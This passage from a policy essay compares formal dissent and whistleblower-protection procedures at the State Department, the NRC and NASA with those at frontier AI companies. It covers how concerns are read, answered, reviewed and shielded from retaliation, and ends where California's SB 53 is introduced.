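The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the body outside management and the board that is best placed to resist a weaker standard. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board must consult the Trust before changing the RSP but does not need its consent. A Risk Report that relies heavily on the dangers of rivals' models needs approval from both the board and the Trust. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of any Risk Report and reject the reviewers Anthropic proposes. It had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report, although senior staff had disagreed over how to rate the risk of misaligned models, according to The Next Web.

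Noncompliance reports go to the board, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not require the company to share them with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust does receive staff comments on Risk Reports, so an employee who objects to a weaker standard might reach the Trust by explaining in comments on the next report what the old standard would have required.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

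Google DeepMind and Meta also have scaling policies, but neither has published a procedure for reporting breaches. Google says its internal policy covers safety concerns even when no rule has been broken. If so, its staff should be able to report a breach of the scaling policy and also object to a rewrite of it. They would then depend less on their scaling policy's exact wording than Anthropic's staff do.

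Meta's planned procedure would send staff reports of a scaling policy breach to senior executives, apparently without a route to the board. But at Anthropic, a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer goes to a board member.

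## Must a senior person read the concern and answer it, and should companies adopt that duty?

The State Department promises that its most senior officials will receive dissenters' messages and that dissenters will get a substantive reply. OpenAI promises less to staff who raise a safety concern, and Anthropic promises less to staff who report a breach of its scaling policy.

| | Dissent Channel (1998 rules) | OpenAI safety concern | Anthropic noncompliance report |
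|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed readers | The Secretary of State and a short list of other officials | The Compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive, or a board member if the report is about the officer; the board gets a quarterly update |
| Deadline to acknowledge | Two working days | Two business days for misconduct reports; none stated specifically for safety concerns | None |
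| Deadline to answer on the substance | Normally 30 to 60 working days | None | None |
| Appeal | None | None | None |

### Reading, replying and deciding

An organisation can require its leaders to read a dissent, to reply to it, or to decide whether the dissenter is right. Leaders who have to read it can't say later that nobody told them, and those who have to reply must give reasons. A duty to decide requires more, because someone has to settle the disputed question, for or against the dissenter, then record the outcome and assign any follow-up work.

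The State Department promises "serious, high-level review and response", which commits it to reading a concern and replying, but not to deciding on it. If the political officer thinks her embassy's human rights check on a foreign army unit was worthless, the Policy Planning Staff has to answer her. But it can do so by explaining why the department considers the check sufficient, without anyone examining the check again.

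In its 2020 study of six agencies, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) similarly distinguished between channels that report dissent and channels that resolve it. Through a reporting channel, leaders learn of views that layers of management might otherwise filter out, but they have to do little else. The Dissent Channel is the best-known example. The US Agency for International Development set up another in 2011, an email account called the Direct Channel, and promised a substantive response within 30 days. An official who helped create it could remember only one use during his time there.

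A resolving channel investigates the dispute and reaches a conclusion. POGO found such channels mostly at agencies whose disputes are technical, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and NASA. These channels take longer and need more of leaders' time, but POGO judged them much more likely to produce identifiable changes.

Part of that difference probably comes from the subject matter. Engineers can often find out whether a valve will fail under pressure, but no panel can establish in the same way whether the United States should back a foreign government. The disagreement in Case A between the researcher and the executives, over whether four days of simple questions could reveal a dangerous ability in a model, is much closer to the question about the valve.

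A duty to reply also does little for the dissenter if any reply satisfies it. Several former State Department employees told POGO that recent answers might simply repeat the administration's position. Joseph Cassidy, who used the channel to challenge the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, did not recall getting a formal answer. These are a few people's recollections, and outsiders cannot check them against the department's recent files.

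### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission resolves a dispute

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the civilian nuclear industry, created its Differing Professional Opinion programme in 1980, a year after the meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant. The steps below come from the agency's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023). The agency revised the programme in March 2026, mainly to make it faster.

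Employees and contractors can use the programme to challenge a technical, legal or policy position that the NRC has already adopted. Staff who object to a draft document use a separate procedure, the Non-Concurrence Process. Allegations of fraud, misconduct or mismanagement go to the Inspector General or another outside investigator, so the NRC, like the State Department, separates objections to decisions from reports of wrongdoing.

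Normally the dissenter must discuss the issue with managers before she files. She then fills in a form describing the agency's position and her own, what could happen if the agency keeps its position, and the alternatives she proposes. She rates the issue's urgency, complexity and safety significance as high, medium or low, and can name people she would like on the review panel. She can prepare her case during working hours.

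The programme does not accept anonymous dissents, but an employee can hide her name from nearly everyone. She gives an unsigned submission to a manager who agrees to act as her surrogate, and he passes questions and answers between her and the panel. An AI company could do much the same through a two-way hotline, which would provide some of the anonymity requested in the 2024 letter while still letting reviewers question the author.

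The programme manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement check that the submission qualifies. They can reject an issue that the same person has already raised, unless that person has significant new information. The programme manager may also arrange a meeting between the dissenter and the official who will decide the case. If the two agree on a solution, the dissenter withdraws the submission.

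Otherwise the agency sets up a panel, normally of three people. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from a different office, and cannot be the dissenter's supervisor. The members need enough expertise to judge the issue. As far as possible, the agency excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. If the dissenter supplied a list of names, one member should come from it. *NRC's Decision Making*, a post by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that people sympathetic to the dissenter won't have a majority. Her nominee can still make sure the other members understand her argument.

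The panel begins by writing a short summary of the issues and asking the dissenter to agree to it. This should prevent the panel from answering a question she didn't ask. The panel then studies records and interviews people, and it may consult outside experts on highly specialised issues. It should ignore the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives.

The panel's report is only advice. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision. This is the weakest part of the procedure, because the person judging the dissent runs the office that the dissenter is criticising. But the dissenter should get a copy of the panel's report, so she will know if the decision-maker has rejected its advice. The decision-maker must also explain the decision in enough detail for an independent reader to follow, and set completion dates for any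 further work. The Department of Energy is stricter. According to POGO, an official there needs approval from a senior department official to depart from a panel's recommendations.

An NRC employee has 15 business days to appeal a decision, but a contractor cannot appeal. Appeals go to the Executive Director for Operations, a senior career official, or to the commissioners if the disputed position came from an office that reports directly to them. The original decision-maker submits their views on the contested points. The appeal decision is final. POGO reported that an employee won changes on appeal in 2019 after their dissent about reactor fuel had initially failed.

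When a case closes, the programme manager posts the file on an internal website so that other staff can learn the outcome. The dissenter may ask the agency to publish it, with or without their name, and management decides what it can release. In a 2017 case, the panel reported on 5 June and the director decided on 28 June. The dissent, the panel's report and the decision were public by 21 July.

### Time, use and staff confidence

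Under the 2023 rules, the NRC aimed to resolve a dissent in 135 business days, or 27 weeks. It allowed ten days each for screening, attempting a settlement and choosing a panel, then 75 for the panel's report and 30 for the decision. An appeal could take another 77. POGO found that most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, when the target was 120.

Staff filed just over three Differing Professional Opinions a year between 2010 and 2018, compared with almost 15 objections a year under the Non-Concurrence Process. They may prefer to object while a document is still a draft and easier to change, but the Non-Concurrence Process also takes less work, which may explain some of the difference.

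The evidence on staff confidence is mixed. In a 2013 survey, 89% of the dissenters who responded thought their panel had reviewed the issues in good time, even though most cases were missing the target. Most dissenters in a 2018 survey cared more about how effective the two processes were than how fast they were. But every respondent to a 2016 survey reported some negative consequence from submitting a Differing Professional Opinion. These surveys can't have covered many people, because there are so few cases a year.

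The NRC now aims to finish a Differing Professional Opinion in 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Mike King, the Executive Director for Operations, said that the agency had been slow to resolve these disputes and that many had little significance for safety. The agency now ranks each dissent by its safety significance, checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue, and lets the assigned staff work only on that case until they finish. In two trials of the draft process, cases took an average of 7.5 business days, down from 59.

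The trials are encouraging, but there were only two, and neither used the longer procedure. Full-time reviewers can save a lot of time, but the panel alone used to have 15 weeks to prepare its report, and the new target for the entire case is at most about four weeks. So some panels will probably have to examine less evidence.

### Deciding at NASA

NASA created its formal dissent process after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. As POGO described it in 2020, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. A manager then decides. If the dissenter is still unhappy, she can appeal up the chain of command as far as the head of NASA, and at least two people have done so.

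NASA usually puts the disputed decision on hold during this process. A manager can go ahead anyway, but must acknowledge the dissent and accept responsibility for the risk. An engineer can therefore challenge a decision but not block it, and it is harder for the manager to claim afterwards that nobody objected. NASA sets no deadlines, however, and two cases took between four and seven months. It also keeps no central record, so it is hard to know how often staff use the process or managers override a hold.

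NASA has a separate system for anonymous safety reports. Staff mail them to a contractor, who removes identifying details before passing them on. In the 33 years to 2020, people used it at least 808 times, or almost 25 times a year. NASA investigates these reports itself, so an agency can act on a hazard without knowing who noticed it. The joint document would be much harder to write if one author were unknown.

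### Why an AI company should have to answer

A written answer makes a particular person responsible for the company's reasons. In Case A, the executives listened to the researcher and released the model. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's policy would have required them to write down why they disagreed with her. If they had to reply, one of them would need to explain why such a limited test was enough, which would be awkward if the real reason was the launch date. They might also have a good answer, such as a longer test by another team that the researcher didn't know about.

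A reply can be useful even when it doesn't change the decision. The Foreign Service Journal (2021) published a proposal for a second dissent channel, for concerns about how the State Department is managed. The proposal's supporters argued that giving reasons for a refusal would make decisions more transparent and help staff feel involved.

The duty would also apply to objections that allege no breach, such as the researcher's in Case A, because it would depend only on how serious her concern was. It would still protect her ability to object if the company later relaxed its scaling policy.

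The record would also be useful to boards and legislators. If the model later helped someone make a weapon, the board could see what the executives had known and why they went ahead. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC for every formal staff dissent related to its current overhaul of nuclear regulation, along with management's responses, in a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted in September. They could ask for those responses because the agency's procedures require managers to write them. Without such a requirement, a legislator investigating an AI company might find only that people had discussed the concern in a meeting.

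In Case A, though, requiring only a reply would leave the executives judging their own decision. The dispute is partly about whether the test was strong enough to detect a dangerous ability, and independent experts could give a useful opinion on that. It is also about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which the company's leaders have to decide as long as the law leaves the matter to them. A sensible procedure would send the technical question to a small panel, then require an executive to answer its report in writing. The executive could still release the model, but couldn't present a disputed test as settled.

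### Lawsuits and volume

Written dissent could end up in court. In an American lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant internal documents, and a memo that predicted the harm would be very damaging. A company's lawyers might therefore tell executives to reply only by phone, or run the whole process through the legal department and claim attorney-client privilege. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not rule out claiming that privilege over discussions of staff reports.

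But the researcher has probably already put her concern in an email or Slack message that a court could also see, so the company can't avoid that risk by refusing to answer. A careful reply might even help its defence by showing that it took the warning seriously and had reasons for going ahead. A written record would hurt a company whose executives had ignored a danger to meet a deadline, but that isn't a good reason to excuse them from keeping one.

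I would worry more about what lawyers would do to the replies.

Cautious editing could leave only a statement that the company takes safety seriously. Requiring that an independent reader be able to follow the reasoning, as the NRC does, would partly prevent this. A company could also send the panel's report to the board and the dissenter before any lawyer shortens it.

Experience in government suggests that senior people would not be overwhelmed with messages. Dissent Channel messages are rare, and the NRC now handles about ten or fewer formal disputes a year across both its processes. The Food and Drug Administration's drug centre, which has more than 5,000 employees, received two submissions for panel review in the nine years before POGO's study and rejected both at the screening stage.

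These numbers may be low partly because staff are afraid or expect nothing to change, so a company whose staff trusted its channel could receive many more concerns. It could ask for the kind of detail the NRC's form requires, and it could answer repeated objections together, for example by sending one reply to a message signed by a thousand people.

The experts would probably feel the burden more than the executives. Few people at any company can judge a biological weapons test, and weeks spent on a panel would take them away from other safety work. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports on a workshop of former NRC officials organised by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports new nuclear power. It recommends matching the effort spent on each dissent to its importance for safety, and finding ways to settle disputes without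 escalating them. Of the 26 former positions it lists for participants, 20 were in management or on the Commission itself. People in those jobs are more likely to have answered dissents than to have written them, but the recommendation about effort is reasonable.

Ranking concerns by importance is harder at an AI company, though. In Case A, nobody knows how dangerous the model is, because the researcher may be right that the test was too weak to show it. An executive who trusts the test will rank her concern low, even though the test is what she disputes. The company should therefore rank a concern by how bad the harm would be if the dissenter were right, and leave the ranking to someone who had no part in the launch.

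### Answering before the launch

The State Department allows six to twelve weeks for an answer, which would often be too slow for an AI launch. A late answer still has some value, because the company can restrict a model after release and may use the same test on the next one. But if someone could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or had already used it to plan an attack, the company could not undo the damage.

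Some government agencies hear objections before they act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its Non-Concurrence Process to consider differing views before it issues a document. When State Department offices cannot agree on a proposal, the office in charge of it must show the objecting office's memorandum to the superior who makes the final decision. That rule protects offices rather than individuals, but an AI company could give individual researchers the same right.

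For example, the company could share its test results with the relevant staff a couple of weeks before a planned launch and set a date for objections. If the researcher in Case A objected, an expert who had not worked on the test would have five working days to review it. One reviewer might be enough, since the Department of Energy sometimes uses a panel of one. The reviewer could give the model the missing search tools and repeat the most important questions. The executive in charge would have to answer the review in writing before releasing the model.

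In an emergency, or if somebody objected the night before the launch, the senior person could go ahead without waiting for the full review. As at NASA, he would have to acknowledge the objection and accept responsibility for the risk, and the board would receive a copy. The full review would follow the release.

Five days might be too short for a difficult question, and companies racing each other will resent any delay. But the original test in Case A took only four days, so a week to check it is not excessive. If a company cannot spare a week to answer a specific warning about biological weapons, its launch schedule is probably too tight.

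Both companies could build on processes they already have. Anthropic already sends staff comments on its Risk Reports to the chief executive and the board, so it could begin by answering the serious ones before approving each report. It would need a separate process for launches that come between reports. OpenAI could give its Compliance team a deadline for safety concerns and bar anyone involved in a disputed decision from reviewing concerns about it. It could also let staff appeal to the board's Safety and Security Committee. POGO recommends that every agency with a dissent channel offer an appeal, heard by someone independent of the first decision.

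## What protects the person who speaks up?

The State Department knows who wrote each dissent message, but it promises to keep the name secret and not to punish the author. OpenAI and Anthropic also ban retaliation, and their staff can use a hotline anonymously. But colleagues can often guess who wrote an anonymous report, and a ban on retaliation does little unless someone other than the offender enforces it. An independent board could often enforce the ban for diplomats until August 2026, when the Justice Department concluded that the board's decisions could not be final.

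### Confidentiality or anonymity

A signed message suits an argument about policy because readers can see, for example, that the author has spent three years in the country, and can ask her what a minister told her. But any of them could also reveal her name. In 2016, a dissent message about Syria signed by 51 diplomats leaked to the press. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the State Department reportedly removed their names before giving the text to Congress.

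Confidentiality can also protect the State Department from its critics. In 1975 a House committee subpoenaed a message by Thomas Boyatt, a diplomat who had criticised the Nixon administration's policy on Cyprus. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger argued that releasing dissent messages would be a disservice to people who had written in confidence, and persuaded the committee to accept a blend of documents instead. Boyatt said the Policy Planning Staff had cut up his memo and mixed it with other material to disguise it.

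The AI companies' hotlines hide the employee's name even from the people handling her report. She typically writes the report on a website run by an outside firm and gets a password instead of an account in her name. The company's compliance staff read the report through their own login and post a question, such as which version of the model the testers used. She logs in again a few days later and answers it. OpenAI says it cannot access the technical data that might identify her. It may ask to meet her, but she can refuse and stay anonymous. If she never logs in again, the staff can't get any more answers from her, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

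The hotline hides the reporter's name, but the details in a report can still identify her. In Case A, the company ran a required safety test that one researcher thought was too weak, and she has already argued about it with her manager and the executives. An anonymous report that the testers had only four days and never gave the model search tools would effectively identify her. Case B, where the company skipped the test, is safer to report because anyone with access to the test records could have noticed the missing results. If 200 people have access, the company learns little about who wrote the report, unless it checks who opened the records that week. Anonymity therefore tends to protect people who report a broken rule better than people who are known to disagree with a decision.

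Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove. An employee who says her manager punished her for a report generally has to show that he knew or suspected she had made it. If the report was anonymous, a manager who guessed it was hers can deny that he suspected her. Someone who signs a dissent message at least has a dated document and a list of recipients. POGO still thinks dissent channels should allow anonymity, because fear of looking disloyal keeps people from using them.

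### How the State Department enforces its promise

Under the State Department's 1998 rules, officials who punish a dissenter or reveal her name to someone unauthorised can face anything from a letter of reprimand to dismissal and, in rare cases, criminal penalties. The dissenter complains to the Inspector General and sends a copy to the director of the Policy Planning Staff. The two offices consult, and the Inspector General investigates if the complaint seems to warrant it. He can recommend a punishment, but the department's senior officials decide whether to impose it.

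Sending the policy office a copy makes more sense when the offender is an ambassador than when he works in that office. In 2019 the Inspector General found that Brian Hook, who had overseen the Dissent Channel in 2017, had removed a career employee from her job for political reasons. Hook denied doing anything improper, and the department did not publicly discipline him. The case did not involve a dissent message, but it may have discouraged staff from sending him one.

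The rules also protect dissenters' evaluations. A supervisor may not mention use of the channel negatively, even indirectly, or give someone a poor rating because of the views in her message. If he does, she can file a grievance. Evaluations matter a great deal to Foreign Service officers, who must leave if they are not promoted in time. But a supervisor can hurt a dissenter without mentioning her message, by praising her a little less than her colleagues. Joseph Cassidy, the former diplomat who had challenged the embassy's strategy in Iraq, told POGO that the system was so subjective that "the potential for stealthy retaliation is significant". He once advised a colleague to use the channel only if this was the issue of her career.

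In the few confirmed cases, the department sometimes repaired the damage to the victim but rarely did much to the offender. In 1978 a department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, the labour officer in Australia who filed so many messages, and that the department had pushed Purcell into retirement. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file but did not penalise the ambassador, who stayed in office for another three years. In 1994, Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel to oppose a visa for the leader of Sinn Féin, the political wing of the IRA. The Inspector General upheld their complaints and the Secretary of State formally reprimanded her, but she kept her job.

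More recent evidence is scarce. The Inspector General's office told POGO in 2020 that the latest two formal allegations of retaliation, from 2014 and 2015, had not been substantiated. The office does not specifically track whether a retaliation complaint involves the Dissent Channel. After about 1,000 employees signed the 2017 message against the travel ban, the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said they should "get with the program or they can go". Bethany Milton, the message's main author, said she never felt any retaliation but knew one person who she believed had suffered it and who had quietly retired.

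POGO found fear of retaliation under presidents of both parties, although some people who had used the channels said nobody had punished them. The diplomats' union gives an annual award for constructive dissent, and some winners have used the Dissent Channel. The handful of confirmed cases is a poor measure of the risk, because people who retire quietly leave no complaint to count, and a complaint that fails may fail because retaliation is hard to prove.

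### Recalls and self-censorship since 2025

The rules against reprisal cover use of the Dissent Channel, but most disagreement in the department takes place in ordinary reports and meetings. Since 2025, diplomats have complained mainly about how dissent is treated in those settings. In an August 2025 email, their union, the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), warned members that they were in "uncharted territory" and that even discreet remarks could be used against them. *Union Says US Diplomats Are Withholding Candid Analysis* reports AFSA's claim that the department recalled some diplomats from abroad after they sent analysis or recommendations that its leaders did not welcome. AFSA's president, John Dinkelman, described widespread fear and self-censorship. He declined to say how many people the department had reassigned because he feared further retaliation against them.

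Tommy Pigott, a State Department spokesman, replied that Secretary Marco Rubio values candid insights but will not tolerate officials who use their positions to undermine the administration. The department therefore decides when a candid report becomes an attempt to undermine the administration. AFSA has a fair reason for withholding names and numbers, but its account is hard to check without them, and the union has been fighting the department over the loss of its bargaining rights.

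In December 2025 the administration recalled its ambassadors from nearly 30 countries (Brangham and Sagalyn, *How recall of career diplomats fits into Trump's foreign policy shift*). By law they had 90 days to find another assignment or face involuntary retirement, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The administration called the recall routine, but Dinkelman called it unprecedented. A president can replace an ambassador without giving a reason, so a recall can end a career without anyone having to mention any dissent the ambassador wrote.

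Changes to the personnel rules have also made reprisals easier to disguise. In 2025 the department made "fidelity" to the administration's policy goals a criterion for promotion in the Foreign Service. In January 2026 it introduced a new evaluation form. AFSA's *State Department’s New Evaluation System Further Erodes Merit-based Promotions* (2026) criticised the form for its vague criteria and for leaving little space for examples of an employee's work. The ban on mentioning dissent works best when a supervisor has to justify a low rating with examples the employee can dispute. She has much less to dispute when she receives a low mark for fidelity with little explanation.

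The department has also dropped its standard of "like penalties for similar actions" from its disciplinary rules, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *FAM Changes* (2026). An employee could use that standard to argue that colleagues who did the same thing were punished less severely, which is one of the better ways to show that a punishment had some other motive.

### The Grievance Board loses the final word

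A diplomat who believes she was denied a promotion or dismissed because of her dissent can file a grievance with the Foreign Service Grievance Board. Its members come from outside the department and the Foreign Service, serve two-year terms, and can be removed only for serious cause, such as corruption or neglect of duty. The board can order the department to correct her file, reinstate her with back pay, or pay her lawyer. Congress made the board's decisions final in most cases, including dismissals, unless a court overturns them.

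The board had less power over promotions and assignments, where it could only send the Secretary a recommendation. He could reject it if he found that it would harm foreign policy or national security. If he objected that it was unlawful, the board made the final decision. This already left a gap in dissenters' protection, because a missed promotion or a dead-end posting is a more likely reprisal than dismissal.

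On 20 August 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal advice other agencies normally follow, concluded that the board's final authority was unconstitutional. Its *Constitutionality of the Foreign Service Grievance Board's Oversight Authority* (2026) argues that the board's members are officers of the United States because they exercise significant government power, and "inferior" officers because the Secretary appoints them. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), a case about patent judges, the Supreme Court held that a Senate-confirmed presidential appointee must be able to supervise how such officers use executive power. Nobody in the executive branch could review most of the Grievance Board's decisions or remove its members at will. The opinion's remedy is for the State Department to ignore the parts of the law that make the decisions final. The board may still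 hear cases, but the Secretary decides them.

Christopher Landau, the Deputy Secretary of State, defended this by saying that the board could overrule the Secretary and the president on whether alcoholism, spousal abuse or even espionage deserved punishment. Daniel Crowley, a lawyer quoted in Government Executive's *State Department board's ability to challenge firings undercut by DOJ* (2026), replied that the board checks whether the department can prove its case. The two sides disagree about the opinion's example, a man whom the department fired for viewing pornography on a government computer and the board reinstated in 2013. Crowley said the department never presented evidence at the hearing that fully supported the charge.

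The constitutional argument is serious, and an elected government has a good claim to control who represents it abroad. But it leaves a dissenter in a very weak position. She sends the Secretary an objection, usually to his own policy, and he also has the final say on any claim that the department punished her for it. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement Condemning OLC’s Claim* says that Congress made the decisions final to give career diplomats an impartial place to challenge retaliation.

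AFSA (2026) said the opinion turned the board into an advisory body, and that it was not yet clear how the department would apply it to pending cases. The opinion is not a court ruling, so a judge could still reject its reasoning. Even with its full powers, the board could be slow. In AFSA's *The Case for Reforming State's Discipline Procedures*, a diplomat describes their own security and disciplinary case, which lasted nearly five years before the board fully cleared them.

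The board's membership has changed as well. In July its chairman, Charles Carron, warned that Rubio had appointed nobody and that the last members' terms were about to end. The board had received nearly three times as many new cases in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members* that new members arrived around the start of October. AFSA says the appointments were illegal because the law requires written approval from the employees' representatives, and the union learned of the appointments only afterwards. If AFSA is right, the agencies alone chose the people who will hear complaints against them.

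The State Department's civil servants can also use the Dissent Channel, but they generally take their appeals to a different body, the Merit Systems Protection Board. Lawfare reports that from March to October 2025 the board had too few members to decide appeals, and that a federal appeals court has since let the president remove its members at will.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, even if it's a safety concern that doesn't allege a broken rule. The researcher in Case A needs only a reasonable belief that her concern deserves a further look. She can be wrong, but she loses protection if she knowingly says something false. OpenAI counts dismissal, demotion and reduced responsibilities as retaliation, as well as subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. It excludes "honest feedback or performance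 management". That exclusion is reasonable, since a person who raises a concern may also be bad at her job, but most managers who wanted to punish a critic would call the punishment performance management.

OpenAI's policy treats retaliation as misconduct, so a complaint about it gets the fuller process, including the conflict-of-interest check. The researcher in Case A would therefore have firmer deadlines for a complaint about how OpenAI treated her than for her original concern about the biological weapons test. OpenAI may also contact her 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether she has suffered retaliation. The policy mentions this follow-up only for certain kinds of misconduct complaint, including retaliation, and does not promise it to people who have raised a safety concern. They would benefit more from it, because someone who has just criticised a launch may not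 yet realise that her manager is leaving her out of meetings.

OpenAI's own staff hear the complaint, usually people in Compliance, Employee Relations or one of the security teams. The policy gives the employee no appeal to anyone outside the company, though she can still go to a government agency.

Anthropic's published policy covers retaliation against people who report a breach of its scaling policy. According to AIWI, the published policy treats such reports as legally protected, but AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic also promises to check its compliance through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI called this a first among frontier AI companies, although it had no details of what the reviews would measure. In the version AIWI reviewed, complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer's behaviour, presumably including retaliation, went to Anthropic's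 President. Under the current scaling policy, they go to a board member.

That policy would protect the researcher in Case B, but it may not protect the one in Case A because she has no breach to report. Anthropic's other policies might cover her, but the company has not published them.

### Does the promise bind the company?

A company that fires an at-will employee in breach of its own policy has not necessarily broken the law. AIWI explains that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it says so and the employment contract does not cancel them. Most American technology companies' contracts include an at-will clause that leaves the decision to dismiss with management. Courts in some states, including California, can treat a written policy as an implied contract, but a signed at-will clause usually defeats that argument. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy that clearly made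 its promises binding beyond what the law already required.

A promise not to retaliate can have some effect even if a court will not enforce it. OpenAI says it may dismiss people who retaliate, which gives a manager a reason to hesitate. Other staff would also trust the company less if it openly broke the promise, and some of them could easily find work at a competitor. The risk of losing their trust protects a respected researcher better than a contractor or a new recruit, and only if colleagues believe the company dismissed the person for speaking up.

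### Dismissals at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case shows how hard that can be to judge. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 and, according to The Information, accused him of leaking.

Aschenbrenner gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. In 2023 he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or research secrets. After a security incident, he shared the memo with some board members. He said this made the company's leaders unhappy and human resources gave him a formal warning. The alleged leak was a document about future safety measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said that he had removed sensitive details first and that such sharing was normal at the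 time. He also said OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it was firing him instead of giving him another warning.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure and that the company appreciated them. She also said that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its security, and that the company had dealt with the incident and told its board before he joined.

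Both sides agree that he raised concerns, but they disagree about why he lost his job. He may have broken a confidentiality rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone else. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who sent similar documents to outsiders, which is information the company has but the public doesn't.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 raises the same problem. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say their outside contacts were part of their jobs. By then OpenAI had a published policy against retaliation, which it lacked when it fired Aschenbrenner. But the policy also lists mishandling restricted data as misconduct, and safety researchers often need to discuss their work with outside experts. If a company enforces such a rule more strictly against its critics than against other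 staff, it can punish them without appearing to break its promise.

OpenAI's policy does not provide for an independent investigator, who could compare the three researchers' conduct with their colleagues'. Diplomats had something close to one in the Grievance Board, which could demand evidence and reinstate someone the department had fired without proof.

### Why the law leaves out most policy dissent

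Federal whistleblower law protects government employees who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026) lists these as violations of law or regulation, mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Congress added in 2012 that the law does not protect a disclosure about a lawful, discretionary policy decision unless the employee reasonably believes the disclosure reveals such wrongdoing or danger.

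The exclusion is sensible because, without it, any official who lost an argument could claim to be a whistleblower. A judge would then have to decide whether the policy had been wise before deciding whether the official's boss could reassign her. Elected leaders would find it hard to change course against their staff's advice. The exception for dangers helps some dissenters, but the danger must be substantial and specific. A diplomat who thinks a new alliance will make war more likely in ten years would struggle to meet that test.

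Another part of the law protects people who exercise a complaint or grievance right granted by a "law, rule, or regulation". That might cover use of the Dissent Channel, since the department's rules create it. The Office of Special Counsel, the agency that investigates reprisals against federal whistleblowers, told POGO that nobody had tested whether it does. POGO wants Congress to protect policy dissent explicitly.

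No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Congress has passed separate protections for particular industries and kinds of violation, such as securities fraud, but these may not cover people who complain only to their employer. AIWI notes that, under the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling, the anti-retaliation rules in Dodd-Frank, the 2010 financial reform law, protect only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

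The researcher in Case A does not allege fraud or a broken rule. Unless one of the newer AI laws covers the danger she describes, she depends on her employer's promise not to punish her. The political officer who thinks her embassy's human rights check was worthless also depends on her employer's promise. In Case B, the researcher has a better chance of legal protection if a law required the missing test, but not if the test was only a voluntary commitment.

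### Is it riskier to report internally?

AIWI cites two figures that seem to show that internal reporting is dangerous. About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in a 2021 report had first raised the matter inside their organisation, but people who had reported internally first accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented.

If both figures described the same group of people, internal reporters would face about six times the risk. Suppose 1,000 people report something and 100 of them suffer retaliation. Of the 750 who went to their employer first, 95 suffer it, or about 12.7%. Of the 250 who went straight outside, five do, or 2%. The same calculation works for any number of cases:

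(0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3

But the figures come from different groups. The 75% covers only people who won awards, which required giving the SEC a successful tip. It leaves out everyone who reported internally and then either saw their employer fix the problem or gave up, so the true share of reporters who go to their employer first is probably higher than 75%.

The answer depends heavily on what share of all reporters went to their employer first. If it was 95%, the two groups would face equal risk. If it was 98%, internal reporters would face only about 40% of the others' risk. Nobody knows the real share, so we can't tell from the two percentages whether internal reporting is more dangerous, or by how much.

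AIWI also cites research by several people, including Stephen Kohn, the lawyer who represented OpenAI whistleblowers. In more than nine in ten of the cases they studied, all brought by employees alleging retaliation under federal whistleblower laws, the employee had reported internally. This figure has the same limitation, because it leaves out people who reported safely.

There is still good reason to expect some extra risk from reporting internally, because an employer cannot deliberately punish someone it does not know about or suspect, and a confidential tip to a regulator may never reach the employer. The National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit that Kohn leads, advises people generally to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers. Kohn's profession gives him an interest in that advice, and he mostly meets people for whom internal reporting went badly. AIWI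 more cautiously advises seeing an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern. That advice may already come too late for the researcher in Case A, who told her manager what she thought of the test before she had any reason to think of herself as a whistleblower.

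## When can a concern go to a regulator, and what must companies provide?

Since January 2026, California has protected some staff at frontier AI companies who report a catastrophic danger to a manager, the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, even if nobody has broken a rule. The European Union protects many more people who report on AI companies, but only if they suspect a breach of EU law. Congress has been considering a federal law since 2025.

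### Who can report what in California

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as much narrower and very light-touch. The details below come from the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws.

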